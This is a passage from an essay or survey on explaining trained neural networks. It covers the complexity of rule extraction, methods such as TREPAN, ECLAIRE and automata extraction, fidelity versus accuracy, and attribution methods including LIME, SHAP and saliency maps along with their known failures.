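Researchers soon asked whether better algorithms could remove these difficulties, and Golea (1996) studied the question theoretically in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) surveyed the field's challenges in *The truth will come to light*, when most techniques dealt with feedforward networks, where signals travel only from input to output. Later proofs about feedforward networks show where the difficulty comes from.

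In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) examined the problem of checking whether a given rule is true of a given network, which sounds easier than extracting one. The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, deciding whether a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R" can all be true together. Any such puzzle can be turned into a network with one unit for each clause and an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

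Nobody knows a method that quickly checks every rule against every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Wurm proved that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, both for networks of on-off units and for networks of ReLU units, a common modern type that outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One counterexample refutes a rule, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network, but making sure that there is none may take exponential time. M-of-n rules are no easier to check than simpler ones.

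Liu and colleagues found that, even with one hidden layer, it is NP-hard to decide whether any input turns a network's output on. If no input does, the shortest set of rules for turning it on is empty, so finding that set would answer the question. No fast method can therefore always find a network's shortest set of rules unless P = NP.

These results describe the worst case. The networks in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, and networks trained on loan or DNA data may be much easier to analyse. The proofs also don't rule out quick methods whose rules are nearly always right, or exact methods that work on simple units such as "at least 2 of 3".

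These hardness results don't favour written rules over weights. Wurm's proof for on-off networks puts the hard problem in the "if" part of the rule, and it works with any network. Wurm also showed that checking whether a set of written rules contradicts itself can be just as hard, so an expert system with enough complicated rules could also be impractical to check.

### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, the rules for one layer refer to units in the layer below, which usually mean nothing to a person. The programs DeepRED and REM-D start at the output and work backwards, replacing each condition in a rule with rules about the previous layer. If a rule has five conditions and each can be met in four ways, replacing them produces 1,024 rules, and repeating this for the next layer multiplies the number again.

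*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication. It runs the training examples through the network and records each hidden layer's activations and the network's answers. For each layer, it fits a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the answers from the activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule about hidden units. For each rule, ECLAIRE then fits another tree to predict from the original inputs whether an example satisfies the whole "if" part. A vote among the resulting rules determines the final answer.

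With the tree-fitting program Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, while that of the older programs grows exponentially. In tests that included breast cancer prognosis and particle physics, they found that ECLAIRE gave more accurate and more compact rules than DeepRED or REM-D. It learns these rules from how the network's units behaved on a set of examples, not from the weights, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for other inputs, whereas each of Thrun's rules holds for every input in its range.

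Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also fit decision trees to activations, but they keep the layers separate, so a reader can follow a decision through the network one layer at a time. For example, they trained a small network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and extracted a program of six rules. The answer is no if one unit in the second hidden layer has an activation of −0.37 or less. This happens if one unit in the first hidden layer has an activation of at most 0.22, which occurs when both inputs are off, or above 0.75, which occurs when both are on.

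Their main tests used artificial data with ten inputs. When only two inputs mattered, the best program scored 94%, against 96.3% for the network it came from. When three mattered, the best program scored 83.4%, against 91.9% for the network. Trieu and Son judge fidelity by comparing accuracy scores like these. This is too generous, because two systems that are each right 90% of the time may disagree on a fifth of all cases.

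The extracted program grows in proportion to the network, and they concede that it may be hard for people to inspect, but it can still be useful. They counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few of the network's 128 hidden units had much influence. They then trained a new network with ten hidden units, and it was just as accurate.

### Networks designed to be read

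Another option is to train a network so that its weights represent a logical formula. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, but in Jan Łukasiewicz's logic it can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. The truth of "x or y" is x + y, with a maximum of 1, and the truth of "x and y" is x + y − 1, with a minimum of 0.

A simple unit that adds its two inputs and a constant, then cuts off the result below 0 and above 1, computes "or" when the constant is 0 and "and" when it is −1. A weight of −1 in place of 1 allows for "not". Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks in ways that push every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. If every unit then matches a logical connective, the network translates exactly into a formula. If a unit doesn't match, a program finds the closest formula it can and measures the average error.

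The results so far are weak. Across six standard datasets, only one formula needed no approximation. It came from an artificial benchmark about cartoon-like figures and was "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each term stands for one particular shape or colour. It classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, but this was a single run, and ten runs with the same training method averaged 71%. Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five medical measurements and classified 85% of 61 test patients correctly. The ten runs reported for that training method averaged 60% with no variation, so the formula can't have come from one of them. Because 37 of the 61 patients were healthy, classifying every patient as healthy would have scored about the same as those ten runs.

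Better training might improve these numbers, so we can't tell from them whether such a design could answer the opacity argument. The argument's first premise is that knowledge is distributed, so it doesn't apply to a fully successful Łukasiewicz network, in which every unit stands for a formula. Much the same is true of KBANN's networks, which people can read largely because they were built from rules. Both designs refute the broader claim that nobody can read knowledge stored as numbers, but they don't help much with an ordinary network that has already been trained.

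An exact formula may also be too long for anyone to read, though Leandro's examples involve only two and five variables. Even when the formula is short, a separate program has to extract it from the network. A bank could publish the formula for its loan decisions, but the network still couldn't answer an applicant's questions about it.

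## Learning rules by questioning the network

A network trained on loan files will produce a decision for any file, even an invented one, but it can't explain that decision to the applicant. A program can therefore run thousands of invented files through the network, record the decisions and look for rules that reproduce them, without reading the network's weights. Researchers call such methods pedagogical because the program learns from the network as a pupil learns from a teacher. Minsky suspected that parts of the brain learn about each other in much the same way.

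The program never looks inside the network, so the number of hidden layers doesn't matter. In *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Hailesilassie (2016) therefore recommended the approach for deep networks, but found that researchers had tried it almost entirely on shallow ones.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presented TREPAN, a program that uses a decision tree to describe a network.

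1. Label the examples. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces the correct answers with the network's own, mistakes included. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle, because its answer is final.
2. Choose where to grow the tree. TREPAN gives each unfinished branch a score of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at that point, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch with a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.05, while one with a reach of 0.2 and a fidelity of 0.6 scores 0.08. TREPAN expands the second. Fewer inputs get there, but it accounts for disagreements on 8% of all inputs, against 5% for the first.
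3. Make up more inputs. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides them further. TREPAN can invent as many as it needs, and in these tests it considered at least 1,000 before choosing each question. If a branch is for applicants with a steady income and no missed payments, every invented applicant there must fit that description. TREPAN picks the other details at random, in line with how common each value is in the training data.
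4. Choose a question. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's different answers, then tries to improve it by building an m-of-n rule. From "at least 2 of A, B and C", for example, it can move to "at least 2 of A, B, C and D" or "at least 3 of A, B, C and D".
5. Decide whether to stop. TREPAN tests each new branch with more invented inputs. If it is confident that at least 95% of them get the same answer, the branch ends there. Otherwise the branch joins the queue and TREPAN returns to step 2, until the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

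In step 3, TREPAN picks each detail separately, so it may create a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The network will produce a decision for this person too, and TREPAN may waste part of a small tree describing the network's decisions about people who can't exist.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the correct answers. The table gives each system's accuracy (the share of new cases it gets right) and the fidelity of TREPAN's trees on the same cases.

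| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

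TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. They also had fewer questions, but an m-of-n question takes longer to read than a simple one. If every condition counts separately, TREPAN's protein-coding tree has 36 conditions and C4.5's has 155, but TREPAN's promoter tree has about twice as many as C4.5's.

The promoter tree also disagreed with its network on one sequence in seven. Each sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so one of the two is right whenever they disagree. The figures in the table imply that the tree correctly classified about 60% of the sequences that the network got wrong. Like the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted, the tree is therefore more useful for finding promoters than for explaining the network's mistakes.

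### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each symbol. It can naturally be described as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a table listing the next state for each state and symbol. The machine accepts or rejects a sequence according to the state it ends in.

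*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L*, a procedure that Angluin published in 1987. Suppose a network has learned to accept strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. It accepts "()" and rejects "(()". These strings are "(" and "((" with the same closing bracket added, so "(" and "((" must lead to different states. Whatever L* adds to "()", the result is the same as when L* adds it to an empty string, so "()" and the empty string can share a state. After enough comparisons like these, L* proposes an automaton.

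L* then requires a check that the machine classifies every possible string as the network does, which no single run of the network can provide. Weiss and colleagues use the network's activations only to find strings on which the two might differ. They build a second, rough machine by grouping similar activations into states. When the two machines classify a string differently, they run it through the network. If L*'s machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* revises the machine. If the rough machine was wrong, they divide its states more finely.

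In the bracket experiment, the machine could handle one more level of nesting after each counterexample, up to eight. No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting, because it would need a new state for every level. Near the end, the search found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although the network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples among random strings instead, the machine they extracted from the same network handled at most two levels, and they found no such mistakes.

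Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction failed, and the last machine L* produced had 134 states and did hardly better than guessing on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine to describe. The questions were more useful than the rules here, since that one string showed that the network had not learned what an email address is.

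Each counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. But failing to find more doesn't prove that the machine and the network agree everywhere. Other researchers have extracted machines from more kinds of networks. For instance, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts them from networks that read numbers instead of letters from a fixed alphabet.

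### Rules that beat the network

A rule set should be faithful to the network, accurate about the world and easy to understand. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. It conflicts with fidelity because a network with complicated behaviour may need a very large tree to represent it. Craven and Shavlik set a limit on tree size for this reason.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out a less obvious conflict, between fidelity and accuracy. Suppose a network gets 90 cases out of 100 right. Rules that copy it perfectly have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Correcting the rules on one of the ten mistakes raises accuracy to 91% but lowers fidelity to 99%. Zhou concluded that researchers had been confusing two projects. Those who use the network as a tool for finding a readable system that works well should ignore fidelity, while those who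 want to know how the network works should ignore accuracy. For the second group, rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they can't be describing what it does.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides a good test of this distinction. Its program starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it matches a network's answers. It then combines and randomly alters the better ones, repeating this for 200 generations. Kodavanti and colleagues tried it on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients with typical measurements, then tested the network and the rules on other typical patients and on patients with extreme measurements.

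The rules were more accurate than the network in only one of nine comparisons on typical patients, but in seven of nine on extreme patients. In one breast cancer test, the network scored 100% on typical patients but only 75.9% on extreme ones, where the rules scored 90.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues think the rules are too simple to pick up the quirks of the training data, and so capture more general principles.

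Kodavanti and colleagues then also rewarded the program for using fewer conditions. In the same breast cancer test, the average rule set shrank from about 39 conditions to 1.5, and its accuracy on extreme patients rose to 92.5%. The rules diagnose these patients impressively well, but it is hard to see how one or two conditions could explain the network. The researchers report how often the rules gave the correct diagnosis, not how often they agreed with the network on the test patients. But since the rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%, they must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients. So the rules mainly explain how to recognise breast cancer, and a doctor relying on the network's diagnosis would learn little from them about why it fails on unusual patients.

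In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues tested whether NeuroRule could work without real patient data. They ran random combinations of measurements through the networks and evolved rules from the outputs. In one heart disease test, these rules were 83.5% accurate on typical patients, compared with 90.0% for rules evolved from real patients. The researchers suspect that the networks perform poorly where they had little training data, and that the rules reproduced this behaviour. If so, the rules were less accurate because they described more of what the networks do.

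### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people shouldn't use copies like these to explain important decisions, because such explanations "must be wrong". If a copy matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who don't know which tenth can't trust any of them. Rudin would use a readable system from the start. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It considers more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict just as well.

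Rudin's claim that no copy can be perfect is too strong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a vote among many decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer on every input. Rudin could reply that a bank with such a tree should throw away the original. That would be sensible if the tree were small enough to read. But a perfect copy may be too big, and then people might still want a smaller, imperfect one.

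To identify the tenth of cases that the copy gets wrong, the bank can run both the network and the copy on each applicant's file. If they disagree, it shouldn't use the copy to explain the decision. This removes the explanations that give the wrong outcome, but it leaves some applicants, likely those with unusual cases, without an explanation.

Philosophers have questioned whether an explanation needs to be exact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares simplified copies to the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that gas molecules have no effect on each other but still helps people understand gases better. Fleisher's main example is a method for explaining single decisions, but the comparison applies to whole trees too. A tree with ten questions could teach people a lot about a network even if it misses some details.

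Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false simplification can be acceptable, but argues that it depends on what the simplification distorts. The gas law works at low pressure because the forces it ignores, those between molecules, hardly affect the result. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that leading methods for explaining AI decisions often introduce harmful distortions of this kind.

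I think this is the right standard, and a fidelity score doesn't measure it. A tree might agree with a lending network on 96% of applicants and disagree mainly on immigrants with short credit histories. The bank's managers would find it a good summary, but a regulator investigating discrimination would not.

Others have tried to measure what people lose by keeping the opaque system. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a system that makes its own predictions, and finds that these predictions are nearly as good as the original system's on the datasets it covers. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation might also predict well, for the wrong reasons.

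Much of the disagreement disappears if the bank uses the tree to make its decisions. The tree then describes exactly how those decisions are made, whatever network it came from. For heart disease, this would have meant accepting TREPAN's 81.8% accuracy instead of the network's 84.5%. Rudin's objection is strongest when the bank still uses the network to make decisions and uses the tree only to describe them.

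### Same answers, different workings

Rudin's second objection is that even a perfect copy can reach the original's answers in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple formula to approximate COMPAS's scores. Their formula used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The formula could then match the scores fairly well while misrepresenting how COMPAS produced them.

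The opposite mistake is also possible. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people into trusting a system. This can happen when other information reveals a forbidden feature. Suppose a lending network uses ethnicity, and an applicant's postcode and surname are enough to work it out. A tree that mentions only postcodes and surnames could reproduce every decision without showing that the network uses ethnicity. A company could also build such a tree on purpose. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) discusses copies that researchers designed to look fairer than the original. Those copies sacrifice some fidelity, so a user can detect the deception by spotting a disagreement. Users can't detect a misleading copy this way if it always agrees with the original.

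A network's answers alone can't show how it reaches them. The bank's small loan network has weights of +2 for a steady income, +1 for owning a home and −3 for missed payments, with a threshold of 1.5. A second network, identical except that its weight for owning a home is 0, makes the same decision about all eight possible applicants. The rule "approve if the applicant has a steady income and no missed payments" therefore has perfect fidelity to both networks, although home ownership raises the score only in the first.

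Suppose the bank starts entering 0.5 for people with a steady income for half the year. A homeowner with such an income and no missed payments scores 2 on the first network, which approves the loan, and 1 on the second, which refuses it. No test on the original eight applicants could have revealed this difference.

Real tests leave far more room for such surprises. There are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible DNA sequences of 57 letters, and Craven and Shavlik had 468 examples. A fidelity score from a fair sample is good evidence about similar sequences but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a similar problem with simplified versions of neural networks, which behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged on unfamiliar kinds, including programming languages that were not in the training data.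 The simplified versions often did worse than the originals there, whereas NeuroRule's rules, which agreed well with their networks on ordinary patients, usually did better than the networks on extreme ones.

Researchers have to compare the insides of a copy and the original network to find out whether they work in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a test that treats each part of the copy as a claim about a part of the network. Researchers change an internal value in the network, make the matching change in the copy, and check whether both answers change in the same way. This test would be hard to apply to one of TREPAN's trees, because TREPAN doesn't link the tree's questions to particular units in the network.

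## Testing which inputs a decision depends on

An applicant rejected by a bank's neural network may want to know what counted against her rather than how the network treats people in general. Someone with access to the network can investigate with a sensitivity test, changing or removing parts of her file and seeing how the output changes. The test doesn't require a description of the whole network, so researchers can use it on networks that no short list of rules would fit.

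### Small changes and single removals

The gradient ∂S/∂x is the rate at which an output S changes when the input x changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. For the score of the bank's small loan network, the gradients are the weights, which are the same for every applicant: +2 for a steady income, +1 for owning a home and −3 for missed payments. They make home ownership look important, although it never changes who gets a loan. In a deeper network, the gradients vary with the input, so they carry some information about the particular case.

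Gradients can also miss an important input. A network that is already certain a photograph shows a bird may hardly react to a small change in any one pixel. A method called Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a blank input x̄, such as a black image, and moves to the real input x in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, in which α goes from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real one:

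(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

A tester can also remove one input, i, entirely. The importance of i is then the network's output for the whole input x minus its output when i is missing, or f(x) − f(x without i).

Removing one input at a time fails in an ordinary case. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has missed payments or has no steady income, and the applicant has both problems. The refusal works like a unit that fires if A or B is on. If the tester removes the missed payments (A), the unit still fires because she has no steady income (B), so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing B instead also gives 0. The method therefore gives neither problem any weight, even though she would have got the loan if she had neither.

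The zeros correctly show that no single change would have got her the loan, but she would be badly mistaken to conclude that neither problem mattered.

### Sharing out the credit

To do better, a tester has to remove inputs in combination. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered versions of one input by removing parts of it at random. It runs them through the network and fits a weighted sum, g, to the outputs. Versions closer to the original count for more. LIME chooses the g that minimises

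Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered version, f(z) is the network's output for it, π(z) is how close z is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. In practice, the penalty limits how many inputs g may use.

The refused applicant's file has only four versions, and the unit fires for all of them except the one with neither problem. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = ¼ + ½A + ½B, so each problem gets a credit of one half. If each removal halves a version's weight, the credits fall to one third, although the network has not changed. Neither fit is exact, because no weighted sum of A and B can reproduce "or". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful g may not exist if the network's behavior is complicated even close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well g fits.

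Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a less arbitrary way to choose the weights. They took it from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

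φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of the set, and n is the total number of inputs. The last bracket is a removal test with only the inputs in S present alongside i. For the refused applicant, whichever of problems A and B is added first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each problem one half.

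Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a decision as a sum of credits given to its inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits and a base value must add up to the output. A missing input must get no credit. If a network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, that input's credit must not fall. They also worked out the weights π(z) that make LIME's fit produce Shapley values.

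This divides the credit but doesn't define what it means to remove an input. A network built for three numbers can't process a file with one missing. The calculation above treated a removed problem as absent. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, instead averages over the values the missing input might have. If half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the other, the unit fires for three quarters of them. Learning that this applicant has missed payments raises the expected output from ¾ to 1, and learning about her income then adds nothing. In the reverse order, her income adds the ¼ and the missed payments add nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each problem one eighth, and together they add up to ¼, the difference between her output and the average.

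### What would have been enough

Another way to read the refusal is that missed payments alone were enough for it, and so was the lack of a steady income. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents a method that finds such reasons and proves that they are sufficient. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that stops guaranteeing it if any value is removed.

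The program starts with all the input values and checks them one by one, dropping each value if the remaining ones still guarantee the output. With the refused applicant, if it checks A first, it drops A because B is enough, and then has to keep B. If it checks B first, it ends up with A. Both answers are correct, and which one the applicant gets depends only on the order of the checks.

A set can also be minimal in this sense without being the smallest. *FAME* (2026) gives an example in which two inputs guarantee an answer only together, while a third guarantees it by itself. Finding the smallest set is much slower because the program may have to search a huge number of combinations.

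So the applicant can receive "neither", "half each", "missed payments" or "no steady income" from tests that all worked correctly. Removal shows which single change would have reversed the decision, Shapley values divide the credit for it, and an abductive explanation identifies inputs that were enough to guarantee it. If she wants to know how to get a loan, she needs what *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the outcome. For her, that set contains both the missed payments and the lack of steady income.

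Guarantees take a lot of computation because the program can drop a value only after proving that no combination of the dropped inputs could change the output. Wurm proved that this rule-checking problem is hard, and the program has to solve it again for every input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tries to reduce the work by merging units that behave alike, so that the proofs cover a smaller network.

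Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In one test, four networks classified a member of Congress as a Republican from 16 votes, and three to five of those votes were enough to guarantee the answer. Across all their small datasets, the average explanation kept about 60% of the input values, and some explanations kept every one. For images of handwritten digits, it kept about 64% of the 784 pixels. The program tried to drop pixels from the top left corner downwards, so it kept mostly those at the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the result is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint about why the network classified an image as a 1 or a 3. They got more natural-looking results when the program tried to drop the pixels furthest from the centre first.

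Anchors are shorter reasons, but they lack the guarantee. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presented the first version. An anchor is a rule about the input, such as "education no higher than high school". Its precision, estimated by sampling, is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original. The later version described in *MAnchors* (2025) searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows a four-word anchor for a positive restaurant review. The anchor kept the prediction positive 97% of the time and had a coverage of 12%. The paper also proves that the method can omit a word needed for the classification if that word appears often enough in the review, presumably because random deletions rarely remove every copy.

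### From single decisions to general rules

An abductive explanation is already a rule, but it may cover very few cases. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, combined thousands of these explanations into rules for a whole network. They used graph networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite each other. The network sorts papers by subject, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two links away.

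For every paper, the program finds a minimal set of words, each in a particular paper, that keeps the network's answer fixed. It then replaces the papers' names with distances, so an explanation might include "this word, in a paper one link away". It trains a decision tree to predict the network's answers from these descriptions and extracts the rules from the tree.

Cavalcante and Rocha compared their method with LogicXGNN, an earlier program that builds rules from the network's internal values and the pattern of links around each item. Both methods used trees of the same maximum depth and described the same networks.

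| Dataset | Fidelity, Cavalcante and Rocha | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

These are large improvements with far fewer rules, but they come from a network that is easy to analyze. It has no hidden units that switch on and off, and its scores are weighted sums, so the program can find each explanation quickly. The guarantee for a single paper covers only deleting words, not adding them, and the general rules have no guarantee.

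A bigger problem is that the rules refer to the words in a paper's explanation, not the words in the paper itself. To apply a rule to a new paper, someone must first run the network and compute which words secured its answer. The tree is therefore predicting the network's answer from descriptions that already depend on that answer, which probably makes 99.9% easier to reach. The rules may be a good summary of what the network relies on, but a reader couldn't use them to classify a paper by hand.

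### Maps that barely depend on the network

For images, researchers usually display the results of a sensitivity test as a saliency map, in which the pixels that mattered most are brightest. A map that highlights the bird and not the branch looks convincing. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency maps by replacing the weights of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned remained. Maps of plain gradients changed a great deal, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. But Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout. A second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels, which memorised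 the training images and could only guess on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about birds or digits. People find the maps plausible because they would look at the object's outline themselves.

In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird stayed visible after several layers had lost their learned weights, but the pattern of positive and negative credits broke down almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a blank one, so some of the image always appears in the map. A person looking at the map could therefore easily miss the change in the credits, which is clear from their numerical values.

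The experiments are good evidence against using Guided BackProp to find faults in a network, since it produces much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Passing the test is weaker evidence in a method's favor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the test was meant as a necessary condition, so a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Designers of newer systems have adopted the test on those terms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier change substantially when the weights are random.

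### Programs built to pass the test

LIME and SHAP do depend on the network's behaviour, but they measure it on altered inputs. Many of these, like some of the inputs TREPAN generates, look nothing like real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this difference.

One program has three parts. The first decides on race alone, and the second decides on an irrelevant feature unrelated to race. The third is a detector, trained on real and altered files, that sends real people's files to the racist part and files that look like part of a test to the harmless one.

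On data about 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS case, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. It removed race from first place for 84% of defendants when the harmless part used one irrelevant feature, and for 67% when it used two. With SHAP, the detector also sometimes classified real files as altered, so the program's decisions matched the purely racist program's for only 91% of defendants.

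The attack works only if the detector can recognise a test. When Slack and colleagues made the detector less accurate, race reappeared at the top of the explanations. This suggests that a regulator could counter the attack by taking real files and changing only the race. The altered files could often belong to real people, so the detector would have little evidence of a test. Crude single-input tests may therefore be safer against a dishonest company than more sophisticated ones, as long as the altered files are realistic.

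### What a credit score cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises an objection that applies even if everyone is honest. It concerns methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which assign each input a credit for the network's output. These credits must add up to the difference between that output and the network's average output on some set of comparison cases, a property Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. They also assume linearity, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own term.

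Suppose a network scores loan applications by income alone, and gives one applicant 0.7 when the average score is 0.5. Income must get a credit of +0.2, because it is the only input. This credit compares her with other people, but she wants to know how a small rise in her own income would affect her score. The credit would be +0.2 whether that rise improved her score or reduced it.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens with any number of inputs, provided the networks are flexible enough to bend in a few places. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in an input, there are two networks, one responding each way, in which that input gets exactly the same credit. Someone who sees only the credit can't tell the networks apart, and so can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at guessing how the output responds.

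A proof about possible networks might not apply to those that people train, so the researchers also trained and tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the credits to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded much to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

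People do use credits in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times to find out. In their example, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this won't work for a whole photograph.

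Létoffé and colleagues make a different criticism of SHAP. One of their examples is a small model with two inputs, both on. When the first is on, the output is always 1. When it is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if it isn't. The first input alone therefore guarantees the output. But SHAP gives it a credit of zero, because it raises the expected output by ¼ if it is added before the second input and lowers it by ¼ if it is added after. The second input gets a credit of ¼, even though it can't change the output while the first is on.

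Létoffé and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps Shapley's formula but counts a set of inputs as worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the refused applicant, this again gives one half each, without averaging over imaginary applicants. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on a scale where 1 means the top inputs match perfectly. The average match was 0.84 for a decision tree that identifies irises and 0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They take this as evidence that SHAP is unreliable. It could equally mean that the two scores measure different things, but either way, anyone who reads a SHAP score as a measure of what guaranteed the decision will be misled.

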